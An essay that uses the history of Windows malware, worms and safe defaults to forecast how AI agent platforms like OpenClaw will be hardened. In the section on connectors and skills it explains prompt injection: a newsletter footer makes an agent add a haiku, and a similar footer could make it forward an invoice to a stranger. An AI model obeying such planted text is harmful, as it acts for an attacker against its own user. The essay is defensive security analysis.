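# What the history of PC malware and sandboxing predicts for the security of AI agents

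## How PCs and AI agents came to trust everything they run

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, run a command or open a web page, and reading each result before taking the next step. Agents that people install on their own computers can generally do anything the person who installed them can do. Programs on home PCs had the same freedom through the 1980s and most of the 1990s, and the writers of malware (software made to harm or exploit the people whose machines it runs on) took advantage of it. Over roughly twenty-five years, the industry added firewalls, limited user accounts, code signing, app stores and sandboxes, mostly after malware had already done damage. A sandbox is an enforced limit on which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Whether agents will follow the same course, and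 how quickly, depends first on how similar the two starting points are.

### What happens when a program asks for a file

An operating system sits between programs and the machine. To open a letter on a modern computer, a program sends a request to the operating system rather than controlling the disk directly, and the operating system can deny the request.

Microsoft built Windows NT for businesses in the early 1990s, and today's Windows descends from it. It uses a routine named AccessCheck to determine whether a program may access a file. According to Microsoft's *Access Checks* (2004), the routine takes a token that identifies the user, a description of the access the program requests, and the file's security descriptor. The descriptor holds a list, and each entry on it allows or denies certain rights to a user or a group. Windows works down the list until it has an answer or runs out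 of entries. Rights from different entries add up, according to Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects*. If one entry lets the accounting department read a file and another lets Anna, who works in accounting, write to it, Anna can do both.

If Windows allows a program to open a file, the program gets a handle, a reference to the open file that records the rights granted. Microsoft's *Windows security model scenario* traces a request through the layers of the system and shows that Windows checks the handle again at each later operation, so a program that opened a file only for reading fails when it tries to write. A program can pass on a copy of the handle with fewer rights but never with more.

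All of this is careful engineering, but the token identifies only the user and does not distinguish between the programs that the user starts. If Anna launches a spreadsheet, a game and a piece of malware, all three carry her token and get the same access she would. This is full user trust, which means that a program, or an agent, may do anything its user may do.

### Why Windows 95 had nothing to check

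MS-DOS and Windows 95 did not get even that far. Both kept local files in a format called FAT, which had "no built-in security mechanisms", according to a December 1994 comparison from the newsletter *Directions on Microsoft* that Microsoft later archived. FAT did not record who was allowed to read a file, so the system had nothing to check a request against. Some MS-DOS programs also controlled the hardware directly. NT blocked them from doing so, which meant it ran fewer of the programs people already owned.

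Windows 95 gave each newer, 32-bit program its own area of memory, so a crash in one program was less likely to bring down others. Of the two systems, only Windows NT completely separated the operating system's code from the applications' code, according to the support article *Choosing a Workstation OS*. Separate memory does little to protect documents, because a program can delete another program's files without touching its memory.

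Microsoft treated security in Windows 95 mostly as a network matter. *Windows 95 Security* describes logons, passwords and rules for sharing printers and folders with other machines. An administrator could also restrict which programs an employee started, but once a program was running, it had full access to the computer. In 2005, the eWeek columnist Larry Seltzer wrote that privilege escalation, which turns a limited account into an unlimited one, did not exist on these systems because "everyone has ultimate privilege".

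Windows 95 could do little to stop installers from overwriting its system files, according to a story by the Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen that OSnews retold. Software companies were allowed to ship copies of many of these files with their products, and careless installers kept replacing new versions with old ones. When the Windows 95 team tried forbidding this, many installers broke. So Windows let the overwrite go ahead, kept spare copies in a separate folder, and quietly put the newer file back afterwards. Some installers then left behind a script that swapped the files at the next restart, before the repair could run. These installers came with ordinary commercial products, not malware, and had as much power over the system as Microsoft did.

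### Viruses, worms and Trojan horses

Malware on such a machine only needed a way to start running. A virus copies itself into other programs or files and runs when somebody runs or opens them. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually without anybody doing anything. Worms did the most to force changes in Windows. A Trojan horse looks harmless or useful but hides a malicious purpose, and it does not copy itself.

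*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives these classic definitions. It warns that much malware had by then come to mix the types, so the labels no longer helped much with cleanup. The labels still help show what each attack depends on. A classic worm needs a flaw in a network service, but a Trojan horse may not need any flaw. NIST's glossary entry *trojan horse* notes that it sometimes works by exploiting the legitimate authorizations of whoever runs it, and under full user trust it has those authorizations from the start.

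Computer scientists had described the missing protection long before PCs were common. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An access list alone cannot do this, because it controls whether a program may read a file but not where the program sends the contents.

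### One agent task, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task in which an agent searches the latest emails for news of an event, writes a short summary, and saves it as a file on the computer. Suppose the event is an office move.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how OpenClaw and similar agents handle a request. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and link to their files, mail and calendars. It appeared in November 2025 and by May 2026 was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each of these agents consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, called the runtime. When the user makes a request, the runtime combines it with the agent's standing instructions, notes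 from earlier sessions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, then sends everything to the model as one long text.

If the text the model returns contains a tool call, such as a mail search for "office move", the runtime carries out the call, appends the result to the long text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps. The model only produces text, while the runtime and its tools access mailboxes and disks using somebody's credentials.

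| Step | What the runtime does | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Get the next step | Sends the text to the model's provider | The user's access key for the model |
| Search the mail | Queries the mail service | The user's mail credentials |
| Read the messages found | Fetches them and appends their contents to the text | The user's mail credentials |
| Save the summary | Creates a file and writes to it | The user's account on the computer |

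The agent has no authority of its own anywhere in the right-hand column. When it saves the summary on a Windows machine, the access check works as Microsoft designed it. It checks the user's token, and would also allow the agent to overwrite last year's tax return. The task required only a handful of messages and one new file, but the agent had access to everything the mail credentials opened and every document its user can open.

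One proposed remedy is to treat the agent as another person on the computer rather than as the user's software. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes giving each agent a separate account with its own home folder, no administrator rights, and network access limited to a list of approved destinations. Unix and Linux can already do all of this. A separate account would protect the tax return but do much less for the mailbox, because a mail service grants access based on credentials, and the user has lent those to the agent.

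Inside the agent, security is closer to that of Windows 95. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model interface, tools, memory and file access all run in a single zone of trust. Some of the security rules are only sentences in the agent's standing instructions, which later text can override. Hosted agents and managed coding assistants tend to have tighter limits. Even the least restricted agent runs on a modern operating system, which still protects its own core and other users' accounts on the machine. The comparison with Windows 95 therefore holds for the user's own data and accounts, which for most people are the part worth stealing, but much less for the underlying machine.

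### Connectors, skills and a haiku about teapots

The mail search in the example went through a connector, a link between an agent and an outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for presenting tools to a model.

A skill is an installable package that extends what an agent can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources, and published the format as an open standard in December 2025. The only required file is a page of instructions with a name and short description at the top. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, agents load only the names and descriptions when they start, and read a skill's full instructions when a task matches. Microsoft's agent framework has a dedicated tool for running any code a skill includes.

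A guide from Scripps AI Enablement summarizes the difference: "Skills carry instructions; MCP carries tool calls." That is a good first approximation, but a connector's description of its own tools is also outside text that steers the model. A skill is also not quite a traditional program, because the model chooses the tool calls at run time. As Pirch and colleagues point out, the same skill can therefore lead to different actions on different days. Marketplaces were offering more than a million skills when they wrote.

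Now suppose the user has installed a skill for summaries, which tells the agent to put the date at the top and keep to five points. One of the emails about the office move is a building newsletter, and someone on its staff has added a line to the footer, as a joke, telling any AI assistant to finish with a haiku about teapots. The agent has to read the newsletter to do its job, and the runtime appends the footer to the same long text that already holds the user's request and the skill's instructions. The agent then saves a summary with the date at the top, five points and a haiku at the end.

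That is prompt injection, in which text in material an agent reads or is given makes it act for an attacker, in this case a harmless one. Nobody guessed a password or exploited a bug. A well-trained model will often ignore such text, but when it doesn't, no access check blocks the action. A footer telling the agent to forward the latest invoice to a stranger could work the same way, provided the agent's mail credentials allow sending.

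Preventing agents from obeying anything they read would make them far less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, while summarizing a software bug report, reads that the bug depends on another and sensibly summarizes both. This case differs from the haiku in where the new instruction came from and how far it changed the task, but current agents cannot reliably determine the source.

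### What would count as hardened

An agent platform is the product in which an agent runs, together with its permissions, its extensions and its update system. "Secure" is too vague a word to forecast with, since every vendor can claim it. A platform is hardened if it passes four tests, each of which an outsider can check:

1. Isolation is on by default. Install the product, change nothing, and have the agent try to read a file outside its working folder and contact an unapproved address. Both attempts must fail because something outside the model blocks them. A polite refusal from the model does not count.
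2. Extensions come from verified publishers and cannot change unnoticed. If somebody alters a skill or a connector after the user has installed it, the platform catches the change before the new version runs.
3. Risky functions, such as unrestricted shell commands, are off until someone deliberately turns them on. The design rule behind this is an old one, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give it as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion".
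4. Most users run a patched version with these settings. This is the hardest to check from outside, because it takes figures on installed versions and settings that vendors do not always publish.

All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined in the spring of 2026 had some form of sandboxing, but only NemoClaw, a wrapper from Nvidia that runs a whole agent inside a sandbox, had it in full. The other three were rated partial, which can mean that the protections cover only some routes of attack or need extra configuration. The researchers concluded that running these agents safely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful setup. Very few people who install an assistant to sort their mail will have that knowledge or take that care, so the default settings matter.

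PC protections also existed long before most users benefited from them. Any protection has four dates: when someone invents it, when a product offers it, when it becomes the default, and when most people have it. Time-sharing computers at MIT and elsewhere had file permissions by 1975, in the form of lists of authorized users. Microsoft's desktop customers could buy the feature in Windows NT by 1994. But a fresh copy of NT 4.0, released in 1996, gave a group named Everyone full control of the system partition, so the permission check there blocked nobody. Many NT users also made themselves administrators to avoid the inconvenience. Home buyers did not get the NT design until Windows XP in 2001, about a quarter of a century after time-sharing computers had file permissions.

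For agents, the first two dates have largely passed. Anyone who wants a confined agent can have one today. Besides NemoClaw, there is IronClaw, a security-minded relative of OpenClaw that runs many of its tools in a sandbox and restricts the addresses they can contact. A useful forecast would cover the other two dates, when confinement becomes the default and when most people have it.

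## How worms pushed Windows to protect itself by default

Windows XP went on sale in October 2001 with a built-in firewall that was off by default. Microsoft turned it on almost three years later, in August 2004, for everyone who installed a free update called Service Pack 2 (SP2). By then, worms had infected millions of PCs. This history begins before XP, with malware spread in a Word document.

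### Melissa and ILOVEYOU needed a click

Melissa appeared on Friday, March 26, 1999, and spread as a macro, a small program stored inside a document. When somebody opened the document, the macro looked for an address book in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and sent 50 emails with itself attached, according to InternetNews' *Melissa Virus Overloads E-Mail Servers*. Each email carried the words "Important Message From" and came from somebody the recipient probably knew. By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, and one organization had received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes.

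Under full user trust, the Melissa macro could read the address book and send mail because its user could, so it did not have to break into anything. An agent can forward an invoice to a stranger for the same reason.

ILOVEYOU worked much the same way in early May 2000, but it was a script attached to an email posing as a love letter. It could also spread through shared folders and chat. By May 8, CERT/CC (2000), a center at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks computer attacks, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected systems.

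In response, Microsoft changed Outlook to block risky attachments and restrict other programs' access to the address book. Securing Office macros took far longer. The Outlook changes helped with email, but the next worms spread without email and without anyone opening anything.

### Code Red and Nimda did not

On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm spread among computers running Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and tried to exploit a flaw in IIS at each one. Any unpatched server it reached became infected and did the same. An earlier version had spread much less because every copy worked through the same list of "random" addresses. The July 19 version fixed this, a change that the internet measurement group CAIDA describes as seemingly minor. By CAIDA's count, this version infected more than 359,000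 machines in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak.

Nimda followed on September 18 and combined the two approaches. It could arrive by email, through shared folders or from an infected website, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001). It also scanned for vulnerable IIS servers and looked for back doors left by earlier worms (CERT/CC, 2001). GAO's *Information Security* (2004), a report to Congress by its audit agency, puts the number of infected computers in the hundreds of thousands and the cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion. Cost estimates for worms are rough at best, as the width of that range suggests.

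### Why Microsoft could not repair Windows 95

Nimda affected both of Microsoft's Windows families, the 95 line (Windows 95, 98 and Me) and the NT line (Windows NT and 2000). Five weeks later Microsoft released Windows XP and began moving home users to the NT line.

Securing the older line of Windows would have required a new file system on every disk, access tokens for users, a check on every request, and proper protection for the operating system's memory.

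After that, Microsoft would have had to deal with existing programs, whose authors had assumed they could write to any file. Protecting a few system files had already broken many installers, and this change would have been much larger. The result would have been very like NT, which Microsoft was already selling, so it moved users to NT instead of rebuilding the code. The move was slow, since many home users probably switched only when they bought a new PC.

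The NT design did not stop worms, though. *Blaster Dewormer Available* (Cherry, 2004) reports that Blaster, the most widespread of the worms that followed, attacked Windows XP and Windows 2000. Some of the programs that waited for network messages on an NT machine were parts of Windows itself and had extremely powerful tokens. A worm that took over one of these programs also got its token, which let it pass the access checks.

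### A memo and a two-month halt

Code Red and Nimda also threatened Microsoft's business. Michael Howard, one of the company's few security specialists at the time, recalled in a Microsoft anniversary article that the two worms led some customers to rethink their use of IIS. That autumn the company paused development of .NET, its new platform for programmers, so that engineers could train in security and look for bugs. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and left him a book he had co-written on secure programming. The following Monday, Gates emailed that he had read and loved it.

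Gates sent his memo to all employees on January 15, 2002, and The Register printed it in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Under the name Trustworthy Computing, Gates told employees to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. "Our products should emphasize security right out of the box," he wrote, which comes close to a definition of a safe default. Gates cited the changes to Outlook as an example of good work, but The Register thought Microsoft had made them only after years of public humiliation.

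More than 8,500 Microsoft engineers paused their work to search millions of lines of Windows code for security problems. Gates had expected this to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost Microsoft more than $100 million, according to Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. That was still far less than the lowest estimate of Nimda's cost, although Microsoft's customers had paid most of that.

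A search like this can reduce the number of flaws but can't remove them all. Windows 2000 reportedly had about 35 million lines of code, and GAO cites estimates of up to 20 flaws per thousand lines, which would mean as many as 700,000 flaws. Most would have had no effect on security, but a worm can spread by using a single flaw that does. The flaw that Blaster used was still in Windows more than a year after the search ended.

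The memo's other weakness was that it mainly shaped products Microsoft had yet to ship. Microsoft promised that its next server version would have all its security settings at the highest level by default, but XP was already in people's homes with its firewall off. XP's first service pack, released in September 2002, changed one default so that laptops no longer connected automatically to unsecured wireless networks, but it left the firewall off. The journalist Paul Thurrott writes in *Programming Windows*, a history of the product, that this service pack paid only "lip service" to the security push.

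### Slammer, Blaster and Sasser

Slammer began spreading early on Saturday, January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database and a smaller version of it. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, so no administrator had time to react.

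Slammer infected at least 75,000 systems, far fewer than Code Red, but its traffic slowed the whole internet. GAO lists canceled flights, cash machines that stopped working, an emergency call center that shut down and a nuclear power plant whose computers could not communicate. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier but, according to media reports, had not installed it on all of its own systems.

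Blaster used a flaw in the part of Windows that lets programs on one machine request work from another. Dacey (2003) gave Congress the timeline in *Information Security*. A research group told Microsoft about the flaw on June 28, 2003, and Microsoft published a patch on July 16. Nine days later another group published code that exploited the flaw, and the worm appeared on August 11. It made computers crash and restart, and the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration had to shut down. Blaster was also due to flood the website that distributed Microsoft's patches, so Microsoft took that address offline first. A week after Blaster appeared, another worm, Welchia, tried to install the missing patch on the machines it infected, but it generated so much traffic that it brought networks to a halt.

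According to early reports, Blaster infected more than 120,000 computers in its first 36 hours. Its true scale emerged only after internet providers complained of continuing strange traffic and Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004. Over the following months, more than 16 million of the systems that connected to Windows Update had the worm, according to OODA Loop, and about eight million of them used the service to remove it. The two counts cover very different periods, but the early one missed most of the infections.

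The Sasser worm, which GAO dates to May 1, 2004, attacked a Windows component that handles logins and security policy, and ran its code with system privileges. GAO cites an estimate of 500,000 to one million infected machines. That may be low, since IT World Canada's *MS* reports that almost 1.5 million customers downloaded Microsoft's cleanup tool in its first two days.

### Patching was losing the race

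Microsoft had published fixes before each of the last three worms. In June 2004 the Microsoft strategist Scott Culp told Congress that the time between a patch and a worm had shrunk from hundreds of days for Nimda to 26 for Blaster and 17 for Sasser (*Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, 2004). GAO dates Nimda's patch to only a month before the worm. Both could be right, because Nimda used several flaws, but Culp's figure for Nimda is less certain than his figures for Blaster and Sasser.

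Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a file to find the flaw. Defenders had good reason to delay installing patches, because some crashed the systems they were supposed to protect. Only 10 of the 24 federal agencies that GAO surveyed tested every patch before installing it. Culp said that customers had installed the Sasser patch at a much higher rate than the Blaster patch, 300 percent higher by Microsoft's figures, but Sasser still spread.

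A firewall does not depend on anybody knowing about the flaw. Blaster reached a PC as an unrequested message from another machine. A firewall that discards such messages stops the worm whether or not the owner has installed the patch, because the vulnerable part of Windows never receives anything. When Sasser was spreading, Microsoft (2004) itself listed a firewall as a protection against it. A firewall would have done little about the earlier worms:

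| Worm | Appeared | Main way in | Patch out beforehand? | Would a firewall on the PC have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | March 1999 | Emailed Word document | It needed no flaw | No |
| ILOVEYOU | May 2000 | Emailed script | It needed no flaw | No |
| Code Red | July 2001 | Web server flaw | Yes | Not on a public web server, which has to accept visitors |
| Nimda | September 2001 | Email, shared folders, websites, web server flaws | Yes | Only some of the routes |
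| Slammer | January 2003 | Database flaw | Yes, by six months | Yes, unless outsiders needed the database |
| Blaster | August 2003 | Flaw in a Windows network service | Yes, by 26 days | Yes |
| Sasser | May 2004 | Flaw in a Windows login component | Yes, by 17 days | Yes |

Windows XP already included such a firewall, but Microsoft shipped it turned off. Thurrott (2010) argued in *Windows XP Service Pack 2 with Advanced Security Technologies Review*, which he wrote in 2004, that turning it on by default could have prevented Slammer and other attacks. That overstates the case for Slammer, which mostly hit database servers, but it is right about Blaster.

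Microsoft had left the firewall off because programs might not work with it. An engineer on the networking team explained in Microsoft's *Windows XP SP2 RC1 Preview* that many programs, including parts of Windows, had never been tested with a firewall running. If something failed, the answer had been to turn the firewall off.

### How "turn on the firewall" became SP2

Todd Wanke, who managed the SP2 project, described the original plan to Thurrott for *Programming Windows*: "we were going to enable the firewall, and we were going to ship it." He expected the job to take about three months. Then his team tried running existing programs with the firewall on, and the plan became "cloudy."

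If the update was going to break programs anyway, there was a case for fixing other things too. One manager emailed the whole division, inviting anyone with a security feature to propose to a meeting, and the next day there was standing room only. Jim Allchin, who ran Windows, approved the larger plan. In an interview quoted in Microsoft's *WinXP SP2* (2005), a colleague remembered him saying, "If we're going to break everything, let's break everything once." When engineers wanted to add a workaround for one program, the managers asked them to look first for a fix in Windows itself.

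All of this went against the company's usual practice. Business customers wanted service packs to contain only repairs, so that they could install them without much thought. The networking engineer summed up this rule as "Thou Shalt Not Add Features". Many teams had already planned security changes for the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn and later sold as Vista, and brought those plans forward to SP2.

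The participants disagree about which worm was decisive. Thurrott's review credits Slammer. Wanke remembered discussing the firewall in June or July 2003, when Blaster "had just hit", but that can't be right because Blaster came out in August. The networking engineer, writing in March 2004, dated the decision to turn on the firewall to six or seven months earlier, which would be August or September. Rebecca Norlander, who had overall charge of SP2, moved over from Longhorn that September, according to SC Magazine's *Leading lady takes the SP2 spotlight*. Most likely Slammer and the flaws already known inside Microsoft led to the modest plan, and Blaster made executives willing to approve the larger one.

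The security work set back Microsoft's schedule. SP2 had been due in the autumn of 2003, but Microsoft finished it on August 6, 2004. Allchin brought work on Longhorn to a near standstill, according to Thurrott, and early in 2004 the company admitted that Longhorn's first test version would slip from late 2004 to February 2005 and the finished product to 2006 at the earliest. Longhorn reached home users as Windows Vista in January 2007. SP2 caused only part of that delay, because Longhorn had already been progressing slowly, with no end in sight, before anybody left to work on SP2.

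The finished update did much more than turn on a firewall:

- Windows now installed critical updates automatically unless the owner chose otherwise.
- Websites could no longer silently install software through Internet Explorer.
- Outlook Express, the free mail program, blocked unsafe attachments.
- Microsoft rebuilt many core Windows files so that a common kind of memory error was harder to exploit.

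The firewall started before the network connection, which closed a gap during startup, but it did almost nothing about outgoing traffic. Microsoft's *Here's why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP* presents that as a deliberate compromise, since a stricter firewall would have annoyed people into turning it off. The choice made sense against worms, which have to get into the machine. It offered little protection against a program already on the machine sending files out, which is the more pressing danger with an agent.

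The update broke some programs, as expected. Microsoft's own customer-management software and the game *Halo* had trouble. Thurrott's print server disappeared from the machines he had updated, and he needed an old, unpatched computer to download an e-book by Isaac Asimov. Microsoft published a guide to testing programs against the update and gave 200 of its largest customers two days of workshops. In July 2004, Seltzer (2004) accepted the damage in *Boo Hoo Hoo for Victims of XP SP2*, writing that Microsoft normally worked very hard not to break old programs, but this time compatibility had to suffer for security.

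Asked whether people would turn the firewall off, Norlander told SC Magazine that companies would vary but that home users would keep the default settings. "They will end up having a firewall and that's great," she said. The same habit of keeping the defaults had left home users unprotected for three years.

The safe default arrived just under 12 months after Blaster, a little over 18 months after Slammer, and three years after Code Red, the first of these worms to need no human help. Anyone using Windows to forecast how quickly agent platforms will change has to choose which worm to count from, and the choice greatly affects the forecast. Microsoft took almost a year after Blaster even though it had already written a firewall, had its chairman's orders to put security first, and was willing to take engineers off its next big product.

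### Did it work?

Microsoft was in a good position to find out, though it also had a commercial interest in Windows. It distributes its Malicious Software Removal Tool through Windows' update services, and the tool checks computers for specific common malware and removes what it finds. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report 7* defines the company's infection rate as the number of computers cleaned for every thousand times the tool runs.

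According to Rains in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, the tool cleaned 60 percent fewer computers running Vista than running XP SP2 in the first half of 2007. It removed 91.5 percent less malware from Vista machines than from those running XP with no service pack.

Those figures also allow an estimate for SP2. For every 100 infections on XP with no service pack, Vista had 8.5. If that is 60 percent below the figure for XP SP2, then XP SP2 had about 21, or roughly a fifth as many as XP with no service pack. This assumes that both percentages use the same measure, and Rains does not explain how Microsoft adjusted for the number of computers running each version. The gap is large enough that some error in the estimate probably wouldn't eliminate it.

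Newer versions of Windows continued to have lower infection rates. In 2010 the tool cleaned 15.9 of every thousand computers running XP with Service Pack 3, compared with 7.5 per thousand for 32-bit Vista and 3.8 for 32-bit Windows 7, according to gHacks' *Microsoft Report Confirms Lower Infection Rate On Windows 7*. The 64-bit editions had lower rates, at 5.3 for Vista and 2.5 for Windows 7.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to Windows. Microsoft suggested that people who chose the 64-bit editions might know more about computers. Early upgraders in general might also know more, while people still running the original XP in 2007, after ignoring three years of free updates, might know less. A gHacks reader suggested that newer PCs also come with newer versions of other software, such as Flash and Java, which attackers often exploited.

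Support also affected infection rates. After Microsoft stopped issuing fixes for XP SP2, infections on it rose 66 percent over two years compared with XP SP3, according to Microsoft. That gap reflects missing patches more than the design of Windows. Workplace use could also distort the comparison, since Microsoft found that computers on company networks were much more likely than others to encounter worms. The tool also undercounts neglected machines, because a computer that never updates may never receive it, and this would make the oldest systems look less infected than they were.

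The best answer to these doubts comes from data for the first half of 2013. Microsoft had begun to measure how often its security software encountered malware separately from how often malware infected the machine. Meisner reported in *New Cybersecurity report now available from Microsoft* that every supported version of Windows had a similar encounter rate, between 12 and 20 percent. Yet XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8. If people on old and new systems encountered malware about equally often, careless browsing can't explain most of the difference. The two measures don't cover quite the same computers, because the encounter figures come only from those running Microsoft's real-time security products. Even so, the two rates together are much stronger evidence than the infection rates alone that newer versions of Windows were harder to infect.

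### Rotbrow

The order had reversed by the last quarter of 2013, when the tool cleaned 25.9 of every thousand computers running Windows 7 and 24.2 of every thousand running XP, according to Graham Cluley's *Your Windows 7 PC is more likely to have malware*. Vista had the highest rate, at 32.4 per thousand.

Most of the increase came from one program, Rotbrow, which claimed to protect people from unwanted browser add-ons. It had existed since at least 2011 without doing anything malicious, so many security companies let it through, according to BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP in last quarter* (2014). By late 2013 it was installing malware. Microsoft added it to the list of programs its tool looked for, and copies that had accumulated over a long period were counted as infections within a few months. Rotbrow was more common on Windows 7 and Vista than on XP, so their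 infection rates rose above XP's.

Microsoft told Cluley that the figures did not indicate how secure each version was. "Deceptive tactics can trick anyone," its spokesperson said. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the years with low infection rates, because the rate counts only the malware that Microsoft recognizes. Computers with Rotbrow had counted as clean until Microsoft began treating it as malware, and nobody knows how many similar programs the tool was ignoring in 2007 or 2010.

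Rotbrow also looks like a case of displacement, in which attackers switch methods after defenders block the first one. Rains had already noticed in 2007 that malware increasingly spread by tricking users. Classic email worms fell from 95 percent of the malware in email in early 2006 to 49 percent in the second half of that year, while phishing and similar attacks took a larger share. SP2 was probably not the only cause, since criminals had also learned that they earned more from infections that went unnoticed. But an attacker who could no longer send a worm straight into a PC had an obvious reason to trick its owner into running malware instead.

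After the tool cleared the backlog, newer versions of Windows again had lower infection rates than older ones, as Microsoft's *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates* shows for the second half of 2014. Rotbrow's victims had installed a program that was presented as protection, so the infection didn't require an unpatched flaw or an open network port, and a firewall that blocks unsolicited incoming connections didn't prevent it.

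## Why permission prompts failed and safe defaults worked

Rotbrow's victims had agreed to install it. It spread on Windows Vista and Windows 7 even though both had User Account Control (UAC), which interrupts the user during installation to ask whether a program may change the system.

A permission prompt moves a security decision from the software to the user. Windows can identify a program and the right it requests, but it can't tell whether the user wants to grant that right. Users can make that decision only if they understand what the program will do and what could go wrong, and they have to be able to refuse without giving up on their task. Suppose Anna downloads a free photo editor, and Windows prompts her to allow or block the installer's changes to her computer. She knows that she started the installer but not what else is in it, and she can't install the editor if she refuses.

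### What Vista asked

Most home PCs had a single account with full administrator rights. Vista gave an administrator two tokens at login, one with ordinary rights and one with full rights, and started programs with the ordinary one. When a program needed more rights, Windows switched to a separate screen that malware could not imitate and asked the user for permission. If the user clicked "Continue", the program got the full token.

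*User Account Control*, published in October 2008 by Fathi, the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reports how people responded to Vista's permission prompts. In Vista's first months, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. Home administrators approved 89 percent of prompts, and 91 percent after Vista's first service pack. In a lab study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

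Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to get past two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC. One customer complained of having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do."

UAC worked much better on programmers. Many programs required administrator rights only because their developers had never tried running them without those rights. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a separate article with the same title, describes fixing this as one of the feature's purposes. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, a drop of 78 percent. The prompts put pressure on developers because a program that triggered one every time it started was bad for business. But the lasting protection came from the ordinary token, which applied whether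 or not anyone read the prompts.

Microsoft decided that its permission prompts were too frequent and too vague. When it tested new designs, 83 percent of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared. After a company executive blamed "click fatigue," Computerworld reported Microsoft's estimate that Windows 7 would also show prompts 29 percent less often.

Google tried changing when Android asked users for permissions. Early Android phones listed every permission an app requested, such as access to the camera, contacts and location, before the user installed it. The user had to accept the whole list or go without the app. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, the phone has asked for a permission when the app first needs it. A request for the camera makes more sense when the user has just pressed a button to take a photo, and the user can refuse it and keep the app. Apps written for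 earlier versions still used the old list, so the change took years to reach all apps.

### A planted command

An approval rate of 91 percent doesn't prove that people were careless, because most prompts follow something the user has just done on purpose. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who judges every prompt correctly will still approve 99.9 percent of them. To measure how people respond to dangerous prompts, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

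Anthropic commissioned such a test for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

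Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked the command. About 17 percent blocked it early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, because the artificial setting stayed the same throughout. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, but that effect would have to be large enough to explain a threefold difference.

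### Autorun

If people can't reliably spot the dangerous prompt, the alternative is to choose for them. Microsoft did this with Autorun, a Windows feature that looked for a small instruction file on a disk when someone inserted it. Software publishers used it to open an installer as soon as a customer put in a CD. Worms used it by copying themselves onto USB sticks with their own instruction files. Windows often prompted users with a menu before running anything, but Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, disguised its entry as the option to open the folder.

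In February 2011, Microsoft used an automatic update to disable Autorun for USB sticks and similar devices on XP and Vista. Autorun still worked for CDs and DVDs, which worms could not easily write to. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that in May the company's removal tool found 59 percent fewer infections per scanned computer on XP, and 74 percent fewer on Vista, than in 2010.

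This comes close to an experiment, because largely the same people were using the same computers, and they did not have to learn anything or answer a question. But there was no control group, and antivirus software may have improved over the same months. Some of these worms could also spread over networks, which may be why infections did not fall further.

Microsoft could make the change with little disruption because few people needed programs to start automatically from a USB stick. Even so, owners of older Windows versions got the safer setting 16 months after it shipped in Windows 7 in October 2009.

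### Office macros and the enable button

Far more people depended on Office macros. Companies used them for budgets, invoices and reports, but attackers had also abused them since 1995. For years, Microsoft compromised by opening documents with macros turned off and showing a button to enable them.

Attackers wrote the documents, so they could use them to persuade readers to enable macros. A typical malicious document showed a blurred page and a notice that the content was protected, and told the reader to click the button that enabled macros to read it. The reader had to judge whether the macros were safe when the most prominent information on the screen came from the attacker.

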